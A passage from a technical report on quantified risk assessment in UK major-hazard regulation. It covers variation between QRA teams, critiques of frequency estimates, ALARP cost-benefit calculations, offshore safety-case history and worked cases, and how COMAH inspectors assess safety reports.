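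In the final results, the average distance at which individual risk fell to 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. At 1 in a million a year, the range was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the number of deaths on the FN curves ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The organisers had invented a dense population near the plant, so these death figures are not estimates for the real site.

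A factor of 100 matters a great deal when an operator compares its results with HSE's criteria, because the tolerable region for the public is no wider than that. Two competent teams could therefore place the same house at opposite ends of the region. An operator cannot rely on an analyst's own margin of error either. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between teams.

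The teams agreed much more on which accidents mattered. All of them found the most important ones, and the six that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which were most and least likely. The seventh team counted the independent failures that each accident would require, without estimating how likely those failures were. It ranked a burst truck tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six ranked it among the least likely.

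### The case for QRA and Miller's case against it

The agreement on ranking is a good reason to use QRA even when the absolute figures are poor. Another reason is that an operator needs some way of adding up many accidents, wind directions and groups of people to see their combined effect. This is why HSE prefers full QRA for studying societal risk, despite the work involved.

QRA also shows how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. In the ammonia example, replacing the emergency valve with one that fails one time in 100 instead of one in ten would cut the individual risk at the house from 1.2 to 0.66 in a million a year. The PLL would fall by less than a third, because most of the expected deaths come from the tank bursting, which the valve cannot prevent. A qualitative assessment might recommend the same valve, but it would not show how much risk remained. HSE's *Application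 of QRA in Operational Safety Issues*, a commissioned study of COMAH decisions, finds strengths and weaknesses in guidance, matrices and QRA, and adds that QRA combined with cost-benefit analysis can justify a measure economically.

The safety engineer Keith Miller, in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019), thinks operators should stop predicting the frequency of major accidents altogether. He accepts statistics where there are plenty of relevant cases, as there are for road deaths. Major accidents are too rare for that, so in his view the figures in a QRA are guesses that a computer makes look scientific. He lists eight errors, drawing on his earlier paper, Miller (2018), *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*. Three of them are particularly serious for the ammonia example:

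- Most data on leaks come from small ones, which may have different causes from the large ones that kill people.
- The models multiply probabilities as if failures were independent, when a badly trained technician might have wrongly calibrated two safety systems.
- An average failure rate ignores what engineers know about the plant in front of them.

Miller's main example of the last error is the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people after a train passed a signal at danger. The railway had earlier rejected an automatic system that should have prevented the crash, partly because an analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. The signal stood on a curve, just beyond a low bridge, and equipment for electric trains partly hid it. Miller argues that no average rate could reflect those defects, and that a ratio of 3.1 was trivial compared with the possible error.

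Miller's arithmetic on the same case is less convincing. He puts the cost of the system at £8.9 million. At the value per life used in the analysis, saving fewer than four lives would have justified that cost. But a single later disaster cannot show that the expected benefit was calculated wrongly, and Miller concedes that the disaster could have been due to chance.

Miller also cites ASSURANCE as an HSE-sponsored study in which predictions of risk varied by four orders of magnitude. ASSURANCE was a European project, and that figure describes the frequencies of individual failures in the first round. Miller does not mention that shared assumptions removed much of the variation for several accidents. His underlying point still holds, because variation by a factor of 30 or 40 is large.

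Miller argues that a court would not admit a QRA as evidence. Guides for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses now discourage complicated statistics, and he advises operators not to depend on calculations that an opponent could easily discredit. He is right that COMAH does not require anyone to calculate frequencies. But a guide to good practice does not by itself make evidence inadmissible, and Miller acknowledges that no court has tested the probabilistic part of a major hazard case. The 1949 judgment that defined "reasonably practicable" also requires the amount of risk to be compared with the sacrifice needed to avert it. An operator can make that comparison in words, but still needs some idea of how large the risk is.

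Miller proposes replacing prediction with a "Well-Reasoned Argument", in which the operator shows that it has identified the foreseeable hazards, understands their consequences, and has effective and independent barriers against each one. The operator then applies every control measure except those that are greatly disproportionate on logical grounds or by the standards society expects. Most of this is sound engineering, and HSE would want it alongside a QRA anyway. Miller reports that in his own explosion studies, detailed physical modelling of a few scenarios cost about as much as QRA and led to better solutions.

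He still uses judgements of probability to limit the list of accidents. In his example, most pipes on a plant are no wider than 100 millimetres, and the few larger ones are very unlikely to fail. An explosion from a larger pipe would also need an unlikely wind and a random failure of the shutdown system, so he would treat it as unforeseeable and plan for the smaller explosion. This multiplies small probabilities without writing them down, which makes it harder to check than QRA, and it relies on the same assumption of independence that he criticises in QRA. Under HSE's stricter guide, an operator may argue that such a sequence is very improbable but must still work out its consequences.

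The most defensible position is between Miller's and that of an operator who treats QRA output as a measurement. QRA is useful for ranking accidents, comparing designs and finding which assumptions matter, but it is much weaker as proof that a risk is just below a limit.

### How much a further measure is worth

Operators need absolute numbers most when they claim that a safety measure costs too much. They compare the cost with the value of preventing a fatality, which is the value people place on small reductions in the risk of death across a population, not the price of a life (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026). If 100,000 people would each pay £16.50 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one expected death. HSE used this £1.65 million figure in 2008.

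*HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets out how large the gross disproportion factor should be at different levels of risk. HSE has withdrawn this circular too, so it is best read as an account of HSE's reasoning.

- Near the broadly acceptable boundary, the limiting factor is at least 1 and possibly at least 2. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from 1.
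- At the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk, it is at least 10.
- Between the two, inspectors use professional judgement.

The limiting factor increases with the risk, which makes it harder to justify leaving out a measure because of its cost. According to the COMAH circular, HSE's assessment team may raise the factor further if hospitals, or many children or elderly people, are within reach of the accident.

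Suppose an accident would kill the same 20 neighbours whenever it happened, with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Each neighbour's individual risk is at the upper limit for the public, so a factor of 10 is appropriate. A new shutdown system would reduce the frequency to 1 in 100,000 and would last 25 years. The number of deaths it prevents is:

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × 20 × 25 = 0.045

At £1.65 million per death, this is worth about £74,000. With a factor of 10, the operator must install the system if it costs up to about £740,000. With a factor of 2, the limit would be about £150,000.

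The result of a cost-benefit analysis rises in direct proportion to the value placed on preventing a death. HSE's guide for assessors uses £1 million as an example, and the Ladbroke Grove analysis used £2.45 million.

| Value of preventing a death | Benefit of the system | Limit with a factor of 2 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £45,000 | £90,000 | £450,000 |
| £1.65 million (HSE, 2008) | £74,000 | £149,000 | £743,000 |
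| £2.45 million (Ladbroke Grove) | £110,000 | £221,000 | £1,103,000 |

An operator making this calculation now should use a more recent value than the 2008 one. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives average values for 2024/25 and recommends testing how much the conclusion changes if they are wrong. In this example, every £100,000 added to the value of a death raises the limit by £45,000 at a factor of 10.

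This comparison uses the net cost. If the system costs £800,000 but is expected to save the operator £100,000 in plant damage, the figure to compare with the limit is £700,000. At the 2008 value, installation is justified only when this saving is counted. HSE also forbids inspectors to accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper, if the better one is reasonably practicable.

Few operators have to present detailed cost-benefit calculations. HSE tells assessors not to expect them in a safety report. Formal calculations are mainly for expensive measures at sites with high risks.

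### When the estimate is too uncertain

HSE acknowledges that the estimated frequency of an accident may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it favours safety when estimates are uncertain. It says that if the uncertainty is large, or the worst accident would create a significant societal risk, the operator should adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight.

HSE invokes the full precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, even if it is unlikely, and the information is too uncertain for anyone to confidently rule out a measure by comparing its costs and benefits.

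Suppose the shutdown system in the example costs £2 million, about 27 times its benefit at the 2008 value. The best estimate then suggests that the operator may refuse it. If the accident is ten times as frequent as the operator thinks, and the system still prevents nine out of ten accidents, the ratio falls to 2.7. The neighbours' individual risk would also be ten times the upper limit. The operator therefore cannot confidently rule out the system, and HSE's rule favours installing it.

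The rule does not justify unlimited spending. A system that cost £50 million would cost about 670 times its benefit, or 67 times if the accident were ten times as frequent, so the operator could reject it without knowing the frequency accurately. HSE already asks for cautious best estimates, so an assessor who adds a margin for uncertainty to a pessimistic frequency may be counting the same uncertainty twice.

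Miller argues that a cost-benefit ratio would have to be many orders of magnitude to be believable, and that the answer would then be obvious without a calculation. HSE's rule is partly consistent with his position, because it stops an operator from refusing a measure based on a modest ratio and a doubtful frequency. Unlike Miller, however, HSE leaves the operator free to produce better evidence. To refuse the £2 million system, the operator would have to show that the true frequency is no more than about 2.7 times its estimate, but the ASSURANCE teams' estimates for a burst pressurised tank differed by a factor of 33.

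## Choosing the depth for an offshore installation

An offshore crew works, and often sleeps, close to plant that could burn or explode, and cannot walk away from a fire. An installation therefore has a temporary refuge, a protected place where people can shelter until the accident is under control or they have to evacuate. In 1992 British law made companies use QRA to show that this refuge was good enough. Offshore companies therefore started with the deepest kind of assessment, and HSE later spent years persuading them that a simpler one would often do.

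### Cullen and the temporary refuge

Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha heard that nobody had properly evaluated the platform's major hazards. His report proposed the safety case and also made recommendations on QRA. Pape (1992), then head of HSE's offshore safety analysis branch, outlined these in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*. In *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, Whewell, a later director of HSE's Offshore Division, recalls that several QRA experts gave evidence to the inquiry. He thinks this left an "implicit understanding" that QRA should be the main way to show the regulator that risks were ALARP.

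The law that followed was narrower than that understanding. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required the safety cases for designing a fixed installation, and for operating a fixed or mobile one, to use "suitable and sufficient" QRA to demonstrate that the refuge and the means of evacuation would make certain risks ALARP. *Marine risk assessment* (2002), a guide that the classification society Det Norske Veritas wrote for HSE, explains that these were the risks from explosion, fire, heat, smoke and toxic gas while people might have to stay aboard after an accident had got out of immediate control. A company also had to evaluate the risk of a capsize or a collision with a ship, but it could choose its own method.

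HSE's first guidance on the regulations went further and set a maximum "temporary refuge impairment frequency", which is how often, on average, an accident would leave the refuge unable to protect the people inside. Suppose a gas fire below the living quarters happens once in 500 years, and one such fire in ten lasts long enough to let smoke into the refuge. That fire adds 1 in 5,000 a year to the impairment frequency, and every other accident that could reach the refuge adds to it too. Whewell points out that only a QRA can produce the total, so a company that wanted to meet the guidance had to do one.

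### Too much analysis in one place and too little in another

Because the law demanded QRA for part of the safety case, companies used it for the rest as well. Many hired specialist consultants, who produced long numerical arguments without knowing much about conditions on the installation. Whewell says that companies increasingly used these calculations to justify not adding safety measures, and that once an installation had an overall figure for "acceptable risk", its managers were reluctant to accept any improvement. Two experts could also reach different conclusions from the same data, so a company could adjust the result if it wanted to.

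*HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995) reports that HSE assessed around 250 offshore safety cases in about two years. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* reports that different people, including consultants, had written different sections of the early safety cases, and that many cases did not connect the hazards they identified with the risk assessment or with the improvements the company planned.

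Whewell is defending a change that his own organisation made, but other evidence supports much of his account. In a survey of the regime that HSE commissioned, and updated in 1999, managers and workers reported safety benefits from risk assessment and safety cases. They criticised QRA in particular, because they found it too mathematical and because HSE and the industry disagreed on how to use the results.

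The QRA requirement also seems to have weakened the assessment of hazards it did not cover. HSE found that companies had assessed marine hazards, such as capsize and collision, less thoroughly than fires and explosions. It suspected that people in the marine industry had come to think risk assessment meant QRA. A company that believed this, and knew the law did not require QRA for a ballast system, might conclude that it only had to follow the shipping rules.

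HSE moved away from its original position in stages. It removed the impairment frequency from its guidance, and by 1998 the guidance favoured qualitative arguments wherever good practice was clear, and qualitative arguments supported by numbers where it was not. Many companies carried on with full QRA, partly because HSE had given little practical advice on how else to show that a risk was ALARP. HSE then published general guidance on ALARP, last updated in 2003, which emphasised good practice and deliberately did not mention QRA.

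The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005, which took effect on 6 April 2006, removed the specific duty to use QRA. The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015 replaced them in most British waters on 19 July 2015 and did not restore that duty.

### HSE's staged approach

HSE explained what it wanted instead in *Guidance on risk assessment for offshore installations*, its Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006. HSE's web page *Fire, explosion and risk assessment* describes the sheet as advice for asset managers, safety managers and safety engineers on suitable and sufficient risk assessment. These readers fit one of the sheet's aims, which was to return risk assessment from contractors to the managers responsible for the installation. HSE still lists the sheet as guidance on safety cases under the present regulations.

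The duty holder starts with a qualitative assessment and moves to a semi-quantitative one, and then to QRA, only where necessary. At each stage it must decide whether there is "anything more that can be done to reduce the risk". It can stop if it can answer from what it already knows. If it cannot tell which of two designs is safer, or whether the safer one is worth its cost, it needs a method that can show this.

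*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the trade association Oil & Gas UK, applies the same test: an assessment is detailed enough if it can distinguish between the options. A risk matrix can do this for most everyday workplace risks. A QRA would be worse for these because nobody could find data accurate enough to show a difference between the precautions. But a matrix is too coarse to justify omitting a subsea isolation valve, which sits on the seabed and cuts off the contents of a pipeline from the platform. A QRA can show how much the valve would reduce the risk.

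One of the association's worked cases goes through the stages for such a valve. A company planned to connect a new well to an existing platform through a pipeline 8 kilometres long and 6 inches wide. It first looked at good practice, but this was inconclusive because some similar pipelines in the North Sea had valves and others did not. It then calculated the consequences of a leak near the platform and found that flames might at first reach the underside of the temporary refuge and the nearby lifeboats. A valve could therefore help, but the company still did not know whether it was worth the money.

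The company carried out a detailed QRA only at this point. The most exposed workers on the platform already had an individual risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, and the new pipeline without a valve would add 4 in 100,000. The total of 3.4 in 10,000 was about a third of the tolerable limit for workers, so the company could not use the limit alone to decide whether to fit the valve. It combined the QRA with a cost-benefit analysis and found that the valve was reasonably practicable. It also bought a spare actuator, the part that moves the valve, because replacing a failed one during operation would be expensive.

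A company can sometimes avoid the last stage by changing the design. If it can build a wall that withstands the strongest possible explosion, it does not need to know how often explosions happen. It needs the frequency only if that wall is impracticable and it must decide how much less protection is enough.

### Large platforms, unattended platforms and mobile rigs

A large integrated platform has wells, process plant and living quarters on one structure. A gas leak in one area may damage the escape routes from another, and a fire wall that protects the refuge may also trap gas and make an explosion worse. A matrix that shows one accident at a time cannot represent these connections well. The staged approach therefore usually leads to QRA for the main fires and explosions, even if the company follows standards for its cranes and workshops.

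A normally unattended installation has workers aboard only for visits. Someone who spends 20 days a year there is exposed to its fire risk for about 5 per cent of the year, and there may be no living quarters to protect. Good practice and a semi-quantitative check might be enough for most decisions, but some can still be difficult, even on a small platform. In a case from Oil & Gas UK, the wells feeding an unmanned platform were producing much more water and less gas than before. The company wanted to remove parts of the deluge system, which sprays water on fires, to save maintenance effort.

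The fire codes specified where a platform needs deluge, but not how much water the fluid from a well must contain to be safe. The company used experimental results and examined every way of operating the wells, including start-up, before it concluded that some areas no longer needed deluge. Because it had to justify removing existing protection, it needed more analysis than the size of the platform would suggest.

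A mobile drilling rig moves between wells, so its owner can reuse much of the assessment of the rig. The work at each new location should concentrate on what has changed, such as the seabed, the weather and the pressure in the well. An ordinary well may need little new calculation, but an unusually high-pressure well could require a detailed assessment of a blowout.

A company that calculates a risk should keep its estimate below the limit by more than the estimate's uncertainty. Oil & Gas UK also warns against using average failure rates for an old platform with known corrosion. Those rates may be reasonable while the platform is being designed, but the company should use evidence of the platform's actual condition once it has been at sea for 20 years.

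### The industry's decision framework

A company can use the staged approach to decide when to stop, but it helps to estimate at the start how far the work is likely to go. In 1999 the UK Offshore Operators Association published a framework for this, which placed decisions on a scale from A to C. Routine decisions at the A end were based mainly on codes and standards, those in the middle on risk analysis, and those at the C end on the values of the company and society.

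Oil & Gas UK revised the framework in 2014. The revision kept the letters, which mark points on a continuous scale, and reduced the bases for a decision to good practice, engineering risk assessment and precaution. Engineering risk assessment here covers fire and explosion models, studies of how equipment fails, risk matrices, QRA and cost-benefit analysis.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Familiar, with clear good practice | New to the company or region, or good practice is unclear | Unproven design or first use |
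| Uncertainty | Very little | Some, but established data and methods exist | Large, with unproven methods or experts who disagree |
| Outside interest | Little or none | Some partners or local media, and some people may object | Strong interest from partners, likely opposition from pressure groups, or national media attention |
| What usually settles the decision | Good practice | Engineering risk assessment, with good practice as the minimum | Precaution, informed by detailed engineering risk assessment |

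The 2014 revision made risk assessment more important for the hardest decisions. Under the 1999 version, as HSE interpreted it, risk assessment had much less influence at the C end than in the middle. The revision requires detailed engineering work at the C end too, and precaution where that work leaves serious doubt. It also stops companies from taking a weighted average of conflicting results. If two methods disagree, the company must re-examine its data and assumptions, or consider whether one of the methods is unsuitable.

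The row on outside interest allows for the possibility that workers and neighbours know something the company has overlooked. They may also reasonably want stronger evidence before they accept a serious risk. This row is still the easiest to criticise, because publicity does not make a pipe more likely to break. The framework limits the damage that outside opinion could do, since the company has to meet good practice and keep the risk below the upper limit even if nobody cares about the decision.

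That minimum also prevents a company from using a calculation to avoid repairs. Suppose a fire pump fails on a platform that will close in two years. A cost-benefit analysis might show that a new pump would cost far more than the value assigned to the few deaths it could prevent in that time. The association rejects this argument for leaving the pump broken, which it calls "reverse ALARP". The company once judged the pump to be good practice, so it must repair or replace the pump unless the original reason for having it no longer applies. The deluge case passed this test because the fire hazard had largely disappeared.

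### Numbers for a routine decision

A decision can be close to routine and still need calculation. Another case from Oil & Gas UK concerns pressure safety valves, which release fluid before a vessel bursts. A large platform has many hundreds of them, and the company has to take them ashore for maintenance. The industry code allowed maintenance intervals of one to six years, depending on a valve's history. Failure rates varied by a factor of almost 100 between valves handling different fluids, so the code was too coarse to set an interval for each valve. A published method for risk-based inspection would have taken too long to apply to so many valves.

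The company developed its own simpler calculation. For each valve, it found the longest interval that kept the remaining risk below a company limit. At that limit, cost-benefit analysis would justify spending less than £100 to remove the risk. The company then shortened the interval for valves with a poor record and did not lengthen it for valves with no record. The association places this case on the border between A and B. The company used numbers because it had a precise question about familiar equipment and enough data to answer it.

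### A pipe that might fall

The association's most serious case concerns a gas platform that was about 20 years old. A caisson, a large vertical pipe that carried drainage into the sea, hung directly above the gas export pipeline. It was corroding, and the company had no inspection data for the parts that worried it most. Two of the platform's 12 caissons had already failed. If this one fell and broke the pipeline, gas would surround the platform. A subsea isolation valve might limit the release to about a minute, but the company could not test whether the valve closed. If it did not close, the release would last more than an hour, and the guidance assumes everyone aboard would die if the gas ignited.

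The company calculated a lower and an upper estimate because it could not defend a single value. Multiplying Oil & Gas UK's figures for the case where the valve fails gives these results.

| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caisson fails | 0.0083 a year | 0.056 a year |
| It hits and breaks the pipeline | 0.17 | 1 |
| The gas ignites | 0.1 | 1 |
| Everyone aboard is killed | Once in about 7,000 years | Once in about 18 years |

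The lower failure rate spreads the two earlier failures over 12 caissons and 20 years. The upper rate assumes that the caissons had been weak enough to fail for only the last three years. The 0.17 probability of a hit came from a model of objects dropped into the sea at any angle. That was optimistic for a pipe already hanging upright above its target, so the upper estimate uses a probability of 1.

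A worker spends about 40 per cent of the year offshore. On these figures, the caisson alone would give that worker a yearly risk of death between 6 in 100,000 and 2 in 100, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. According to the guidance, the individual risk was "highly likely to be intolerable", which seems too strong for a range that starts well below the limit. The decision to stop production was still sound because 76 people were normally aboard, the company's planned floating hotel would raise that number to 300, and the company had no good evidence that the true risk was near the lower end.

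More elaborate modelling would not have helped much, because the main unknown was the condition of the steel. The company's plan for restarting therefore relied on inspecting the caisson, fitting a restraint to hold it if it failed, checking both frequently, finding out whether the isolation valve worked, and removing the caisson as soon as practicable. The company assumed that the inspection and the restraint would each fail one time in ten, together reducing the risk a hundredfold and lowering the upper estimate to once in about 1,800 years.

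That hundredfold reduction depends on the two safeguards failing independently, the same assumption that caused trouble in the fuel companies' LOPA studies. Inspectors who overlook corrosion might also approve a restraint fixed to weakened metal. Even with the full reduction, the societal risk with the floating hotel alongside and the isolation valve failed was above the company's threshold for reporting risks to senior managers. The company therefore needed some confidence in the valve before it brought the extra people alongside.

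### Two marine examples

Ships and floating installations have long relied on rules from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, and from classification societies, which set standards for hulls and machinery and inspect them. The rules draw on long experience but seldom record which accident each one should prevent, so HSE says that following them does not by itself satisfy the duty to assess risk. HSE names three main influences on the choice of method: the stage of the installation's life, the number of people an accident could kill, and the novelty, uncertainty and outside concern captured by the industry framework. Two invented cases show how these influences can lead to different depths of assessment.

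In one example, the owner of a floating drilling rig wants to replace an old ballast pump with a similar model. Ballast pumps move water in and out of tanks to keep the rig level and at the right height in the sea. The international code for mobile drilling units recommends at least two independent pumps, so that the system keeps working if one fails. Under the code, the system should also be able to raise the rig from its deepest normal operating position to its storm position within three hours.

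The rig could capsize if the ballast system failed, so the owner should not rely on the code alone. But the equipment is familiar and the owner has years of maintenance records, so a qualitative study of how each component could fail, and what would happen next, is probably enough. It might show, for example, that both pumps draw power from the same switchboard. The owner could then give one pump a separate supply without calculating how often switchboards fail.

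In the other case, a company is planning a floating production ship with a new hull shape for a stormy part of the Atlantic. It is worried about green water, a solid mass of seawater that comes over the deck in a wave and could smash process equipment. HSE warns that there may not be enough research or experience to ensure that classification rules protect floating production systems against this hazard.

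The first assessment has to be rough because much of the design is undecided. A team can compare possible layouts in a workshop while it is still cheap to move equipment or raise the deck. Once it has a preferred design, it should model the waves, test a scale model, and calculate the risk for different deck heights. If one method predicts serious damage once in 5,000 years and another once in 200, the company cannot use either figure to reject a higher deck until it understands why they differ. If it cannot find out, it should assume once in 200 years.

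Either accident could kill most of the people aboard. The second needs much more analysis because the company has little experience of the new hull and has to make an expensive choice that it cannot easily reverse.

### How this differs from COMAH

HSE's onshore guidance ties the depth of an assessment more closely to the level of risk, while the offshore guidance gives more weight to the decision the company has to make. This is a difference of emphasis, because guidance that Oil & Gas UK quotes makes rigour proportionate to "the complexity of the problem and the magnitude of risk".

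In the three cases about safety valves, the subsea valve and the caisson, the platforms had individual risks of between 2 and 3.1 in 10,000 a year, before adding any risk from the new pipeline or the caisson. The companies needed a simple calculation for the safety valves, a detailed QRA for the subsea valve, and an urgent physical inspection for the caisson. A test based only on the background risk would have given all three much the same depth of assessment.

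The difference probably reflects the kinds of site each regime covers. COMAH sites range from isolated warehouses to chlorine works beside towns, so the worst possible accident distinguishes well between them. On almost any crewed oil or gas platform, the worst accident could kill most of the people aboard. If platforms were sorted this way, nearly all of them would need QRA, which is roughly what happened after 1992.

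A weakness of a test based on decisions is that someone has to notice there is a decision to make. No one will calculate the benefit of a new valve unless someone proposes fitting one. A company could also ask too narrow a question, such as which of two cheap alarms to buy, and never consider moving the equipment that makes the alarm necessary. The onshore test is harder to avoid, because a dangerous site needs a deep assessment whether or not its operator is planning a change. Offshore, the duty to evaluate all major accident risks in the safety case provides some protection, as long as the company looks for improvements while it does so.

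Under both regimes, good practice is the minimum, the search for hazards must be thorough at every depth of assessment, and more is expected of an operator whose plant is new or poorly understood. The level of detail can also depend on the stage of the project. HSE says that the information needed in a COMAH report depends partly on whether the operator is about to build a plant, start it up or modify it. Similarly, an offshore designer begins with a rough comparison and adds detail later.

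Onshore and offshore assessments are most alike when an onshore operator has already found its risk tolerable and is considering a particular improvement. The operator of the ten ammonia tanks could stop calculating once it knew enough to choose an emergency valve, and an offshore company choosing a subsea valve would stop for the same reason.

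## How inspectors decide that an assessment is deep enough

When a COMAH safety report reaches the competent authority, an assessment manager divides it among specialists, who each test one aspect against the authority's *Safety Report Assessment Manual*. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists nine sets of criteria in the 2015 edition, ranging from mechanical engineering to emergency response. The predictive criteria matter most for depth. They cover how the operator identified its major accidents, estimated their likelihood and consequences, and concluded that the risks are ALARP.

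HSE says that assessors look for the same content as they did under the previous manual. Its guide for highly flammable liquids, which has six top-level predictive criteria and 15 sub-criteria, is therefore still a reasonable account of how a predictive assessor works, even though HSE wrote it for the 1999 regulations. HSE has renumbered parts of the manual, so the criterion numbers in older guides may not match the current ones.

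### From first reading to team conclusion

The predictive assessor first forms a view on proportionality, so that the amount of analysis in the report does not influence their judgement of how much the site needs. This view depends on the type of report as well as on the hazard and the risk. A proposed plant may face a stricter ALARP test than an existing one, because its designers can still remove hazards cheaply. HSE assessors and inspectors also spend more time on a site whose risks are ALARP but near the top of the tolerable region.

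As in the chemical warehouse example, the assessor then applies every top-level criterion but tests the sub-criteria in proportion. For a chlorine works beside a town, the sub-criteria about event probabilities could take up much of the assessment. HSE tells assessors not to treat the criteria as a tick list, but they must still show on the completed form that they considered all of them, and record their reasons for each conclusion so that someone else can check them.

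At the end, the predictive assessor tells the assessment manager whether the operator's method of finding and analysing hazards is fit for purpose, whether the report covers every major accident, and whether it quantifies the consequences well enough. The whole team considers whether the risks are ALARP, which makes sense because no single specialist can answer that question. For example, a predictive assessor can work out that a shut-off valve prevents most deaths, but a control engineer is better placed to judge whether the valve will close.

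HSE bases assessment on prima facie evidence, which supports a claim as long as nothing contradicts it, so the team does not ask for proof of every claim. For a site's electrical systems, for example, an operator can supply fault studies for one typical high-voltage and one typical low-voltage switchboard, and a record of who may operate them. A report can therefore pass assessment before anyone has confirmed that the rest of the equipment matches the samples, and inspectors have to check that on site.

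### One written deficiency

When a report fails a criterion, the assessor has to say what is missing and what the operator should do about it. HSE's guide includes a specimen entry, paraphrased here.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 3.3: the operator should find every potential major accident and choose a representative set to analyse |
| Place in the report | Page and paragraph number |
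| Comment | The operator has left out the sudden failure of a vessel and the loss of everything in it. The report fails the criterion, so the operator must provide more information |
| Issue category | The team decides at its final meeting |

The gap is serious because the sudden failure of a full vessel is often the accident that could kill the most people, so an operator that overlooks it may have chosen too shallow an assessment for the whole site. The operator could reply by describing the failure, calculating how far the fire would reach, and explaining why the existing measures are enough. The assessor does not tell it to carry out a QRA. The issue category only affects the inspection plan, which sets out what inspectors will follow up at the site.

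HSE reports that it asked many operators for more information on the extent and severity of their possible accidents. If the doubt is about the plant rather than the document, an inspector can visit the site. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who finds a breach of safety law can serve an improvement notice, which gives the operator a deadline for putting it right. If an activity risks serious injury, the inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice. Under COMAH, the authority must also prohibit operation when the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

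That last duty depends on the state of the safety measures, so a badly written report alone does not trigger it. If an operator has an excellent emergency shut-down system but describes it poorly, the authority should ask for a better explanation. It may have to stop the plant if the system has not worked for a year, however well the report describes it.

Ireland, which implements the same European directive, gives its inspectors more direct power over safety reports. Under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), an inspector can accept a report that meets the criteria, ask for further information if it does not, or reject a seriously deficient report and require a new one.

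### Challenging a decision

A British operator that disagrees with a decision by the authority can first ask for an explanation and then challenge the decision. This procedure, which the authority and industry developed together, covers decisions meant to bring an operator into compliance with the law. HSE publishes a guide to it.

An operator can appeal against an improvement or prohibition notice to an employment tribunal, which can cancel, confirm or change the notice. An improvement notice is suspended during the appeal. A prohibition notice normally stays in force, because the danger may be immediate.

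In the specimen case, the operator would be unlikely to succeed by arguing only that a vessel failure was improbable, because it still has to describe severe but improbable accidents. It would do better to show that the report already covers the accident under another name, or that another scenario in the representative set has the same consequences. The authority also charges operators for some of its regulatory work, so a confusing report can cost the operator money even if the plant is safe.

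### What makes judgements consistent

Two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same report, particularly over words such as "sufficient" and "proportionate". HSE relies on the assessment team to limit these differences. It also gives assessors exemplar reports, shares experience between offices, and suggests that they consult colleagues who know the site or plans to build nearby. The military has a similar arrangement for its own sites, which COMAH excludes. Under DSA (2020), the Defence Safety Authority's rules for explosives sites, an assessment manager leads a team of specialists in explosives, fuel storage, structural safety and other fields.

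HSE does not expect safety reports to be uniform, even when inspectors judge them consistently. A competitor's shorter report is therefore weak evidence that the authority has treated an operator unfairly, unless the two sites also have similar surroundings and safeguards.

Despite these arrangements, consistency has been hard to achieve. The consultancy RAS says in *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* (Chemical Industry Journal) that industry and regulators began work on a common guideline partly because the authority's enforcement was inconsistent. RAS helped to develop that guideline and sells advice on following it, so it has an interest in presenting the old arrangements as inadequate. But HSE also took part in the project, whose stated aim was to make risk assessment under COMAH more consistent.

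### Different depths for people and the environment

HSE and the environmental regulator, which together form the competent authority, can properly ask for different depths of assessment at the same site. HSE normally leads on risks to people, and the environmental regulator on risks to rivers, soil and wildlife. The environmental regulator asks whether an accident could be a "major accident to the environment", which it judges by how far the damage would spread, how severe it would be, and how long natural recovery would take.

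At the rural pesticide warehouse described earlier, a qualitative assessment may be enough for the risk to people. But if a fire broke out, water from the hoses could wash pesticides into a river that supplies a town and supports protected fish. The environmental regulator could reasonably want an estimate of how often this might happen and a calculation of how far the pollution would travel. At a toxic gas works on an urban industrial estate, HSE might need a QRA while the environmental regulator needed much less.

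The regulators still have to coordinate, because many safety measures affect both people and the environment. Firefighters might protect the river by using less water, but the fire could then burn longer and send more smoke towards the few people who live nearby. An operator that wrote two separate assessments might miss this conflict.

According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the duty to take all measures necessary covers only major accidents, which also limits what the environmental regulator can demand under COMAH. If a site could not cause a major accident to the environment, the regulator must use other laws, such as those on environmental permits, to deal with smaller pollution risks.

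### Long reports and inherited QRAs

Operators and their consultants often complain that safety reports have grown out of proportion to the hazard. Manton and Eccles, in *A simple end-to-end guide to COMAH report writing and Management*, say that the report for a terminal with only a few tanks can reach 400 pages. They partly blame official guidance. The edition of the assessment manual they describe was 109 pages long, and operators use it as further instructions for writing reports, although the authority wrote it for its own staff.

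An operator overwhelmed by all this may pay consultants to write the report. Manton and Eccles, themselves consultants, warn that this can have devastating results. Their extreme example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft whose crash killed 14 people. The official review in 2009 found that the project team had failed to read its contractor's reports carefully, had wrongly classed a catastrophic fire risk as tolerable, and had "outsourced its thinking". The review recommended that future safety cases be succinct, proportionate and "home-grown".

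The same thing could happen at a chemical site if the people who run the plant cannot follow the report about it, although the Nimrod case was military and its failings went well beyond the length of a document. Manton and Eccles recommend that the manager of each part of the plant take charge of the corresponding section of the report. They also want a firm selection of accident scenarios. A complex site may have up to 1,000, and they would expect about 100 to represent them.

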